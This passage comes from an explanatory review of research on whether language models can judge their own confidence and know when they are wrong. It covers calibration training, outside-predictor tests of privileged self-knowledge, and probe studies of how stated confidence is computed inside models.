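All three models improved on unfamiliar questions, and the gains held when the models stated their confidence in words instead of numbers. This was a small change, though, because the instructions defined "high" as 66% to 100% and gave ranges for the other words too, so a model could have chosen a percentage and converted it to a word.

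In a harder test, Llama had to express its uncertainty without being given a scale. It wrote remarks such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", which GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, converted into percentages. Across all five question sets, the trained model's remarks had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model's remarks and 0.67 for the trained model's own numbers. This is better evidence that the model had learned more than how to fill in a number.

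Much of what the trained Llama model learned may still have been how to predict a question's difficulty. When Li and colleagues asked for its confidence before it answered, the AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.59 for the untrained model, which is more than half of the usual gain. An outsider can also judge a question's difficulty without seeing an answer, although the model's activations may already have contained some information about what it was going to write.

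The training subject also mattered. When the researchers trained Llama on maths problems instead of HotpotQA, its AUC on trivia stayed at 0.60.

### A failed plan and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to report how reliably it answers each question. Before collecting the test results, Cacioli registered the method and a rule for when to stop. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, with an AUC of 0.55. A probe of its activations reached an AUC of 0.84, so the activations contained much better information about its reliability than its stated confidence did.

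Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Each question's confidence label ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all of them were. As planned, training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low labels, and the model learned to write 95% almost every time. Its AUC fell to 0.51 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. Under the registered rule, the project had to stop.

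Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This time the AUC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. The model almost always stated either 95% or 5% confidence, and it was right 77% of the time at 95% and 22% of the time at 5%. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.50. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the filter, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop.

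A fix made after a failure deserves less trust than a planned test, because a researcher who tries enough changes will eventually find one that works by luck. But this fix addressed an obvious fault, and the control makes it unlikely that training on arbitrary labels would have produced the same gain. The paper estimates the gain in AUC at 0.17, although the difference between its two published figures is 0.22. Even the smaller estimate is too large to be explained by chance variation in the test questions. The result is reasonable evidence that this training can work on trivia, but it comes from a single training run of one small model.

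The evidence of transfer is much weaker. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.62, but accuracy also rose, from 54% to 77%. Two thousand trivia questions can hardly have taught the model that much, and Cacioli suggests that a change in answer format may have contributed. The higher accuracy alone could have raised the AUC. The control model is of little use for comparison, because Cacioli could extract an answer from only 66 of its 498 responses.

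The labels count right answers, although the paper describes them as self-consistency, which measures how often answers match. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its label would be 5%. The ten-answer signal had an AUC of 0.999 because it used the answer key to predict which answers were right. Agreement alone had an AUC of about 0.8 for the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested on trivia. Cacioli acknowledges that Gemma may have learned to recognize the kind of question it always gets right without learning to judge its uncertainty.

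### Yes, no and "I don't know"

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found more transfer between formats. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. A "yes" earned 2 points if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, while a "no" always earned 1 point. This is confidence-weighted grading with two levels, and "yes" earns more on average when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. To train each model, the researchers scored copies of it with small random changes to the weights, then moved its weights towards those of the best copies.

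The clearest result came from Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose accuracy stayed at about 42%. Its discrimination rose from 0.20 to 0.93 on a version of d′ that compares how often the model said "yes" for right answers and for wrong ones. Larger Qwen models also improved, but their results are harder to interpret because their accuracy rose by 10 to 16 percentage points.

The researchers then used a format absent from training, in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. They measured how often its decision to answer matched whether it was right. This rate rose from 52% to 65% for the 1.5B model, from 60% to 78% for the 3B model and from 60% to 67% for the 7B model. These gains suggest real transfer, though a change in how often the models say "I don't know" could also raise the rate, and the researchers don't report d′ for this format.

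They also taught the 1.5B model half of a set of facts about invented events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge. On questions about the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65 while accuracy stayed at about 51%. Difficulty prediction explains this poorly, because an outsider reading the questions would have little way of knowing which facts the model had learned. The model may only have recognised questions from its earlier training, but most outsiders would still lack that information about its past.

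*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports transfer in another direction. Llama 3.1 8B was trained only to decide whether to answer a question or pass it on, and its stated confidence then matched the uncertainty in its answers more closely. However, that uncertainty may be a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

These successes are compatible with the failure that Steyvers and colleagues found. Saying whether you know an answer, replying "I don't know" and passing a question on each involve judging one question, whereas a comparison requires the model to judge two. Different formats may also draw on different information. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) found that surface signs of difficulty were more closely related to models' confidence ratings than to their decisions to pass questions on.

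### Skills that carry over without self-knowledge

Some trained models can judge other models' answers. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that a thousand graded answers were enough to train uncertainty estimates that generalised well, and that many models could estimate both their own uncertainty and that of other models. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model, much smaller than GPT-4o, to judge GPT-4o's answers. Its average AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own confidence. About three quarters of that advantage came from one of the five question sets, and on the others the Llama model did only slightly better than GPT-4o.

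Training can teach a general skill that helps even in a completely different format. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare pairs of worked maths solutions, using a stronger model's verdicts as labels. In this exercise, the models never had to say how sure they were of their own answers. After further training in maths, a model with 14 billion parameters still scored 5.6 points higher than a conventionally trained one on a test of when to decline a question. The researchers think the model learned to recognise unreliable reasoning and applied this skill to its own work.

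## Whether a model knows more about its own answers than an outsider does

A model that is good at judging answers in general may have no special information about its own. In the outside-predictor test, researchers train two predictors on a record of which questions model A got right. One predictor uses A's activations, and the other uses those of a different model, B. The researchers then compare how well the two predict A's errors on new questions.

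Suppose two predictors estimate whether model A will answer correctly, one using A's activations and the other using model B's, and both reach an AUC of 0.75. The predictor using B has no access to A's activations, so it must rely on features of the question, such as an obscure subject, and on how A has done on similar questions. If A's own activations are no more useful than that, predicting how hard a question is for A is enough to explain both results.

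If a predictor that reads model A's activations forecasts A's errors better than one that reads model B's, A's activations may just describe the questions better. Researchers can check this by swapping the roles and forecasting B's errors. Better descriptions should give the predictor that reads A an advantage both times, while private information should help each predictor only with the errors of the model it reads. Researchers can therefore remove most of the effect of better descriptions by averaging the two results where a predictor forecasts the errors of the model it reads, then subtracting the average of the two where it forecasts the other model's errors.

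### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic ran an early version of this test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Each model answered every trivia question 30 times and was then trained to predict, before answering, how likely it was to be right.

Only A was right on 650 test questions, and only B was right on 826. A's average prediction was 46% for the questions only it got right and 41% for those only B got right. B's average was 48% for its own group and 41% for A's. If the models had judged only general difficulty, both would have given higher average predictions for the same group. But each model had trained on its own record and could have learned its weak subjects from it, as an outsider could.

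Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's record. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUC of 0.863, but B predicted its own successes better than A predicted them, with an AUC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. They called these results "mixed but encouraging".

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more negative conclusion with newer models and the academic questions in MMLU. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer each question correctly, and 77.6% of its predictions were right. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same record to predict Llama's correctness, got 78.2%. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. The AUCs are more useful, and the averages below come from those that the two teams published for predictors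 that saw only the question.

| Models compared | Average AUC, own errors | Average AUC, other model's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath's A and B | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.013 |

Each difference is small enough to be chance, though all four favour the model's own predictions.

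When the predictors could also read the answer, outsiders did better. For the two largest models, the average was 0.81 for a model's own answers and 0.83 for the other's. One likely reason is that a model tends to accept its own wrong answer when checking it, while a model with different gaps in its knowledge can spot the mistake.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models at once. This general predictor predicted which of Phi-3-mini's answers were correct with an AUC of 0.876, although Phi-3-mini was not among the eight. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record reached 0.853. The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't test privileged access, but it does show how much one model's errors resemble another's.

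### What the question gives away

Even a small outside model can predict a language model's errors well. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used sBERT, a text model less than 0.3% of the size of Llama 3 8B, to predict Llama's errors. sBERT contains little factual knowledge, but it can identify a question's topic. Its AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets.

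A predictor can use several shortcuts to judge whether a model will answer a question correctly. Llama may be strong in science and weak in history, so the subject alone helps predict its errors. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some question sets also have incomplete answer keys. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

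The researchers then removed some of these shortcuts, by dropping two-option questions or by testing on subjects absent from the predictor's training.

| Question set | AUC, sBERT | AUC, probe of Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, no two-option questions, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
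| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Without the sBERT comparison, an AUC of 0.89 on ParaRel would look like impressive self-knowledge. The probe of Llama still did better than sBERT on every dataset, and Seo and colleagues treat this lead as an estimate of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. That is probably too generous, because Llama understands questions much better than sBERT does, so its activations could also be a better guide to how difficult a question is.

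Their other measure is harder to explain that way. They told Llama to answer in one word and recorded the probabilities it gave to its most likely first words. Those few numbers can carry little information about a question's subject, yet on new subjects in ParaRel they gave an AUC of 0.73, slightly better than the probe, which used thousands of activations.

### Questions on which models disagree

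Ashuach and colleagues replaced the weak outsider with models of similar size, using Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math questions (MATH and GSM1K). HotpotQA was given without its supporting paragraphs, so the models had to answer from memory. The probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The researchers probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUCs.

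On the full test sets, a model's own activations were not consistently better than outsiders' at predicting its errors. Gemma's were slightly better at predicting its errors on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of Llama's and Qwen's errors, so Gemma's advantage looks like general skill at predicting errors rather than self-knowledge.

Agreement between the models could still hide a private signal. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe of Gemma could often predict Llama's errors by detecting whether Gemma itself remembered the answer.

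On the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes of a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. Their advantage was about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC, which is much less than five points out of 100. They had no advantage in mathematics. The table shows the differences in AUC from a later check that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

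| Model forecast | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

These questions were hard for every probe to forecast. The published figures imply that the smaller models' own probes averaged an AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual questions. Choosing the best layer increases the smaller models' advantage to a still modest 0.03 to 0.08.

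Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes on these questions but didn't retrain them there. In this subset, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so a probe trained only on these questions could learn to predict Llama's errors by detecting when Gemma can answer correctly. Its predictions would seem to reflect a lot of information about Llama, even though the probe used only information about what Gemma can answer.

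Leaving the probes unchanged creates a smaller problem. A probe of Gemma trained on all the questions has learned that when Gemma knows the answer, Llama usually does too, which is wrong every time on the disagreement questions. Part of the 5% may therefore reflect a handicap for the outsider. That handicap could arise only if Gemma's activations carried information about Gemma's own memory, so the result still supports private signals of some kind, but it doesn't show how strong Llama's signal is.

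The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model. The researchers think it comes from the model retrieving particular facts, which would explain why there was no similar advantage in mathematics. To see what else the probes were using, they reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes given only these words kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets. The forecast may therefore depend a good deal on whether the people and places in the question appeared in the model's training data.

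The mathematical result is narrower than it might seem, because the probes examined the model at the end of the question, before it had started its working. They couldn't have found any private information the model might gain later, such as about a slip in the fourth line of a solution. The experiment also didn't measure what the models said about their own confidence.

### Predicting what a model will do

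Stronger evidence of privileged access comes from a different task in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), in which models predicted their own behaviour, whether or not it was correct. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of the text it would write if asked to complete a certain sentence. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on records of their own and each other's behaviour, then tested them on new tasks.

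| Model predicted | Predictions by Llama | Predictions by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.5% right | 31.8% right |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% right | 49.4% right |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22% of the time, although it had never been trained to predict the new behaviour.

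*Looking Inward* suggests that a model may simulate itself, working out internally what it would write and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed when the text was longer. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write any better than if they had always guessed the most common sentiment. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when challenged. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time. The training brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge.

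The main result also has a possible explanation that doesn't involve introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models can differ in their training data or in the patterns they learn easily. Those differences alone might make Llama's habits easier for Llama to learn.

Even if the models did simulate themselves, that would help them less with judging whether an answer is correct than with predicting it. A model could work out what it would answer without learning whether that answer is right. The simulation might still provide a useful clue, such as how strongly the model favours one answer over the alternatives. Binder and colleagues proposed testing confidence in the same way and noted that only the 2022 experiment with two 12-billion-parameter models had tried it.

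Later studies of behaviour disagree. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen and Llama models learned to predict each other as well as they predicted themselves. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, and that the predictor's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used their own measured history to predict their behaviour. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same history. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it better than explanations by outside models, including stronger ones. Some of those models could draw on reasoning that the outside models hadn't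 seen, but the advantage also appeared in a family of models that doesn't write out such reasoning.

### A stricter definition

A report can be correct and depend on an internal state without being introspective. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

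"Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI" requires introspection to be more reliable than any process that a third party could use without special knowledge and with the same amount of computation or less. In its experiments, four models from OpenAI and Google were asked whether their temperature, the setting for randomness, was high or low. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence on request nearly always reported a high temperature, and those that had written a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than chance.

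The same standard would be hard to meet for confidence. The general predictor that Xiao's team built from an 8-billion-parameter model judged Llama 3 70B's answers with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own judgement. Llama had no training for this task, so the result doesn't rule out introspection after training. But its confidence figures would have to beat those of an outsider that needs far less compute. Losing to an outsider that needs much more compute wouldn't count against it.

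Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show why it is useful to compare a model's predictions about itself with those of simple outside predictors. Earlier researchers had taken labels from a model's activations and found that the model could learn to predict them, which seemed to require access to its internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, because a model could use a private state without representing it as a state of its own.

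### A signal the model may not report

Even if a probe of a model's own activations clearly did better than an outsider, that would show only that the information is there, not that the model can report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this difference in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. They tested versions of OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers publish copies from throughout its training.

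| Stage of training | Probe right | Model's own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 98% | 11% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99% | 90% |

At the early stage, a simple probe could find the altered sentence almost every time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. The probe even beat chance on a network with random weights, which can't have learned to monitor itself. The disturbances were artificial, and the gap between the probe and the model depended on where the researchers made them. When they disturbed a slightly later layer of the released model, its answers were right only 38% of the time.

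Studies of confidence show the same gap to different degrees. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe was better calibrated and discriminated better than the model's stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes could detect corrupted steps in a model's working, while its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible. But in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's stated probabilities separated good forecasts from bad ones as well as a probe did, with an AUC of about 0.76 for both. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.09, so the model's probabilities needed only a change of scale.

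### Before and after training

No published study appears to have run the outside-predictor test on the same model before and after confidence-reward training. The RLCR experiments used a similar outside predictor, a separate classifier, but it predicted the errors of the model rewarded only for correct answers.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) comes closest to testing whether training increases a model's advantage over outsiders in predicting its own accuracy. After models were trained to make these predictions, the correlation between their confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the first figure came from the models' stated confidence and the second from a probe. The paper also examines which signals the new confidence followed. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares activations before and after calibration training, which can show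 where the model changed but not whether an outsider could have made the same forecasts. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) compares a model trained to state its confidence with outside assessors and probes, whose improvements didn't hold up consistently on unfamiliar subjects. It doesn't test whether training increased the model's advantage over them.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one only for right answers and the other for calibrated confidence as well. The original and both copies would then answer the same new questions. For each version, researchers would use the same record of its answers to train a probe on its activations and several outside predictors, including at least one stronger model. The outside predictors would have to read everything before the model states its confidence, including its working and answer, because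 the model has that information too.

| Result in the copy rewarded for confidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Calibration improves but discrimination doesn't | Relabelling |
| Stated confidence discriminates better, but outsiders do as well | Difficulty prediction, or errors visible in the text |
| Stated confidence beats the outsiders, but the probe's lead over them hasn't grown | The model learned to report a private signal it already had |
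| Stated confidence beats the outsiders, and the probe's lead has grown | Training strengthened a private signal |

The copy rewarded only for right answers is there to show how much of any change comes from extra practice at the task.

Agreement between models would still be a problem. One solution is to test on equal numbers of questions that both models got right, both got wrong, only the first got right, and only the second got right. The outsider's own success would then be uncorrelated with the other model's, so it would neither help nor hurt the outsider's predictions.

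The test would also have to be large. With 2,000 questions, chance alone commonly moves an AUC by about 0.013, nearly as much as some of the advantages that Ashuach and colleagues found. Detecting a change in an advantage that small would take many more questions, and several training runs in case the result of one was a fluke.

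## What a model's stated confidence is computed from

To learn what a model's confidence figure depends on, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the figure changes too.

### When the signal forms

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google DeepMind, where they also work. Gemma first answered thousands of trivia questions and got 77% right. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with Gemma's answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. The ratings had an AUC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

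Gemma might compute a confidence rating only when it reaches the request for one, using the earlier question and answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it has read it and retrieve that assessment later. The order of the prompt makes it possible to tell which, because the activations at each token, or piece of text, can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The answer comes first, then a line break, then the request, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request. If they already contain a confidence signal that affects the rating, Gemma began assessing the answer before it reached the request.

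One way the researchers looked for such a signal was steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations. To find a pattern for confidence, they took 25 questions with the highest rating and 25 with the lowest, and subtracted the average activations of the low group from those of the high group. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the pattern couldn't simply mark right answers. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings on other questions, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the rating. It had no effect at the token after the line break.

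In patching, the researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which dropped high ratings to the lowest level. Then they restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all of it, which is unsurprising because the model produces the rating directly from that position.

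The ablation experiment left the answer unchanged and replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated questions. This partly disrupted the ratings, most of all in layer 25, while the same change at the next token had no effect. Ablation is better evidence than steering that Gemma normally relies on a signal at the line break, because steering shows only that such a signal can change the rating.

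### Swapping one answer's confidence for another's

The line break could still carry the content of the answer, and later layers could compute confidence from that content. The researchers tested this by swapping activations between questions.

Suppose Gemma is almost certain that a hare's nest is called a "form", but rates its confidence very low when it answers who won an obscure tennis tournament. The researchers run the hare question again with the same answer, but insert the activations from the tennis question at the line break. If the rating falls, the inserted activations may have carried low confidence. But they may also have carried information about tennis, which could have disrupted the rating by itself.

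The control inserts activations from another question that Gemma is sure about, such as one about a capital city. These activations contain just as much foreign content, but they come from a confident answer. If foreign content were the cause, they should lower the rating for "form" as much as the activations from the tennis question do. The researchers also ran the comparison in the other direction, inserting high-confidence and low-confidence activations into questions with low ratings. They matched the questions and answers for length, since a mismatch could also affect the ratings.

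Swapping in low-confidence activations at the line break lowered high ratings, and swapping in high-confidence activations raised low ones, both by more than the controls did. The effect was strongest in layer 26, and swaps at the next token didn't produce it. So the activations at the line break contain information about confidence that the rest of the model can use, even when they come from an unrelated question.

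To trace where the signal goes, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the final token's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect occurred in earlier layers. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

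However, a good deal of the information must normally travel by routes other than the line break. In the original, longer prompt, cutting every later token off from the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break had access to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the line break is probably one of several overlapping mechanisms, though they consider it the main one.

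The main results held for maths problems and for a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. They held only partly for Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping still worked, but ablating the line break made no difference, apparently because the confidence signal was also spread through the written reasoning.

The experiments are limited in what they can show about self-knowledge because Gemma rated an answer that it read in a prompt, and any other model could have read the same question and answer. The researchers describe the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A different model with similar knowledge might make that evaluation just as well, but the experiments didn't test one.

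### More than token probabilities, but not better

Gemma's confidence ratings reflect more than how probable each token of the answer was when the model wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues summarized those probabilities in six ways, such as their average and their minimum, and together the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Altering the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on the rating.

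The researchers take this as a sign of sophisticated self-evaluation. But a signal can be separate from the token probabilities without predicting correctness any better. The average token probability separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 of its ratings. Some of the additional 38% may therefore have little to do with correctness and could reflect, for example, how plausible an answer sounds. The ratings also weren't very stable, since those Gemma gave when it first answered the questions had a correlation of only 0.63 with its later ones.

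### Where the figure departs from the signal

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the point at which good internal information fails to reach the stated figure. They trained two kinds of probe on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. One predicted how often the model would get a question right and explained 55% of the variation in that rate. The other predicted the model's stated confidence and explained 85% of its variation. The two kinds relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model represents its likelihood of being right separately from the confidence it states.

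The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to a right angle. Probes with unrelated directions can also make similar predictions if the activations they read tend to rise and fall together.

Miao and Ungar also compared two prompts, using another method to find the directions. The directions for high stated confidence and for accuracy had a similarity of +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 when it had to solve the problem and rate itself in the same response. In the combined task, then, the two directions pointed partly away from each other. RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward, also has the model give a solution and a rating in one response, so it would have to overcome any such conflict.

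In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two models with about 3 billion parameters each, from the Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one and changed nothing else. They kept the cases in which this made the model less likely to give a high rating, and traced which components were responsible for the change.

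Most of the effect came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers, and this group was largely the same across three question sets. The models have more than 500,000 connections between components, and removing the 3,000 most important ones eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high figures over low ones.

Putting in the right answer also changes the wording, so Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements. In their example, the model has answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation.

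| Replacement for "architect" | Type of replacement | Average change in preference for high figures |
|---|---|---|
| Politician | Right answer | −8.50 |
| Political leader | Right answer in other words | −8.24 |
| Priest | Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Board game | Unrelated words of similar length | −8.68 |

The averages over many questions are all similar. Replacing the model's own answer with the right one lowered the preference for high figures about as much as replacing it with nonsense did, because in both cases the model's own answer was gone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence is in what it said rather than in what is true.

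That conclusion holds for the cases selected for the study, in which the correct answer made the model less confident. In other cases the correct answer made it more confident, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So these models have some components that respond to correct answers. The study identifies what causes their overconfident mistakes, which is only part of how they compute their stated confidence.

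Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the ten most important components while the model rated its answers. These are the results for the Llama model on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, moderate strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Replacing the components' output with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The interventions affected only the rating, so accuracy stayed the same. Replacing the components' output gave the best calibration but a worse Brier score than moderate steering. Since accuracy was fixed, the worse score must come from worse discrimination. Removing the components' individual signals therefore seems to have removed useful information along with the excess confidence.

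A simple formula fitted afterwards to the model's confidence figures, without changing its activations, improved calibration even more, reducing the ECE to 0.008 on held-out questions. Changing the scale could therefore correct most of what was wrong with the figures, and relabelling does nothing more than change the scale.

Zhao and colleagues found little overlap between the components that inflate confidence and those that retrieve the answer. Only three components were in the top ten for both. This fits the finding that the activations that start Gemma's answer don't affect its confidence rating. An informative signal could form just after the answer, and later components could then raise the stated confidence. Neither team tested these two ideas together.

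### Whether the rating depends on the answer

If a model's confidence rating depends only on the question, the rating can at best predict how hard the question is. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue that this lack of dependence on the answer is a main cause of overconfidence. They found that models mostly gave similar confidence to right and wrong answers, and propose further training to make the rating depend on the answer.

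This may still be consistent with the experiments on Gemma, in which wiping out the answer sent high ratings to the bottom of the scale, because wiping out an answer is a much bigger change than exchanging one plausible answer for another. A model may give high ratings only when a sensible answer is present, yet rate two sensible answers almost the same. The rating would then depend on the answer but do little to expose mistakes.

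### Whether models act on their confidence

A model's stated confidence figure could have no connection to anything else the model does. Games that never ask for a figure avoid this problem. In the Delegate Game, which Ackerman describes in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong should pass those on.

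Most of the recent models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured how strongly each model's decisions correlated with whether it had answered the same question correctly before, controlling for topic, question length and other visible signs of difficulty. The highest correlation across all models and four question sets was 0.3. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, the highest was nearly 0.5. The spread is a fairer measure for a model whose internal signal predicts its errors poorly.

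The models often used visible cues badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing a question to the teammate were associated with better performance by the model, so the models were passing along the kinds of questions they were good at. Several did this with questions that had a numerical answer. Habits from training also made their decisions about when to pass worse, and OpenAI's models tended to answer too often even when the teammate was better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

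In another game, Ackerman told models that their previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing them the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a comparison version, models were told that their answer had been "lost in transmission". Relative to that version, models changed their answers at most about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models did well enough on both question sets to rule out simpler strategies such as picking at random. The models in these games came out in 2024 and 2025, and the later ones tended to do better, so current models may well do better still.

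In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for causation as well as correlation, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. They first made the models answer every question and recorded the probability of the chosen option as a measure of confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

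GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty did, where difficulty meant how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Its decisions therefore reflected more than a general sense of which questions are hard. But acting on its confidence helped only a little, raising its accuracy on the questions it did answer from 64% to 69%.

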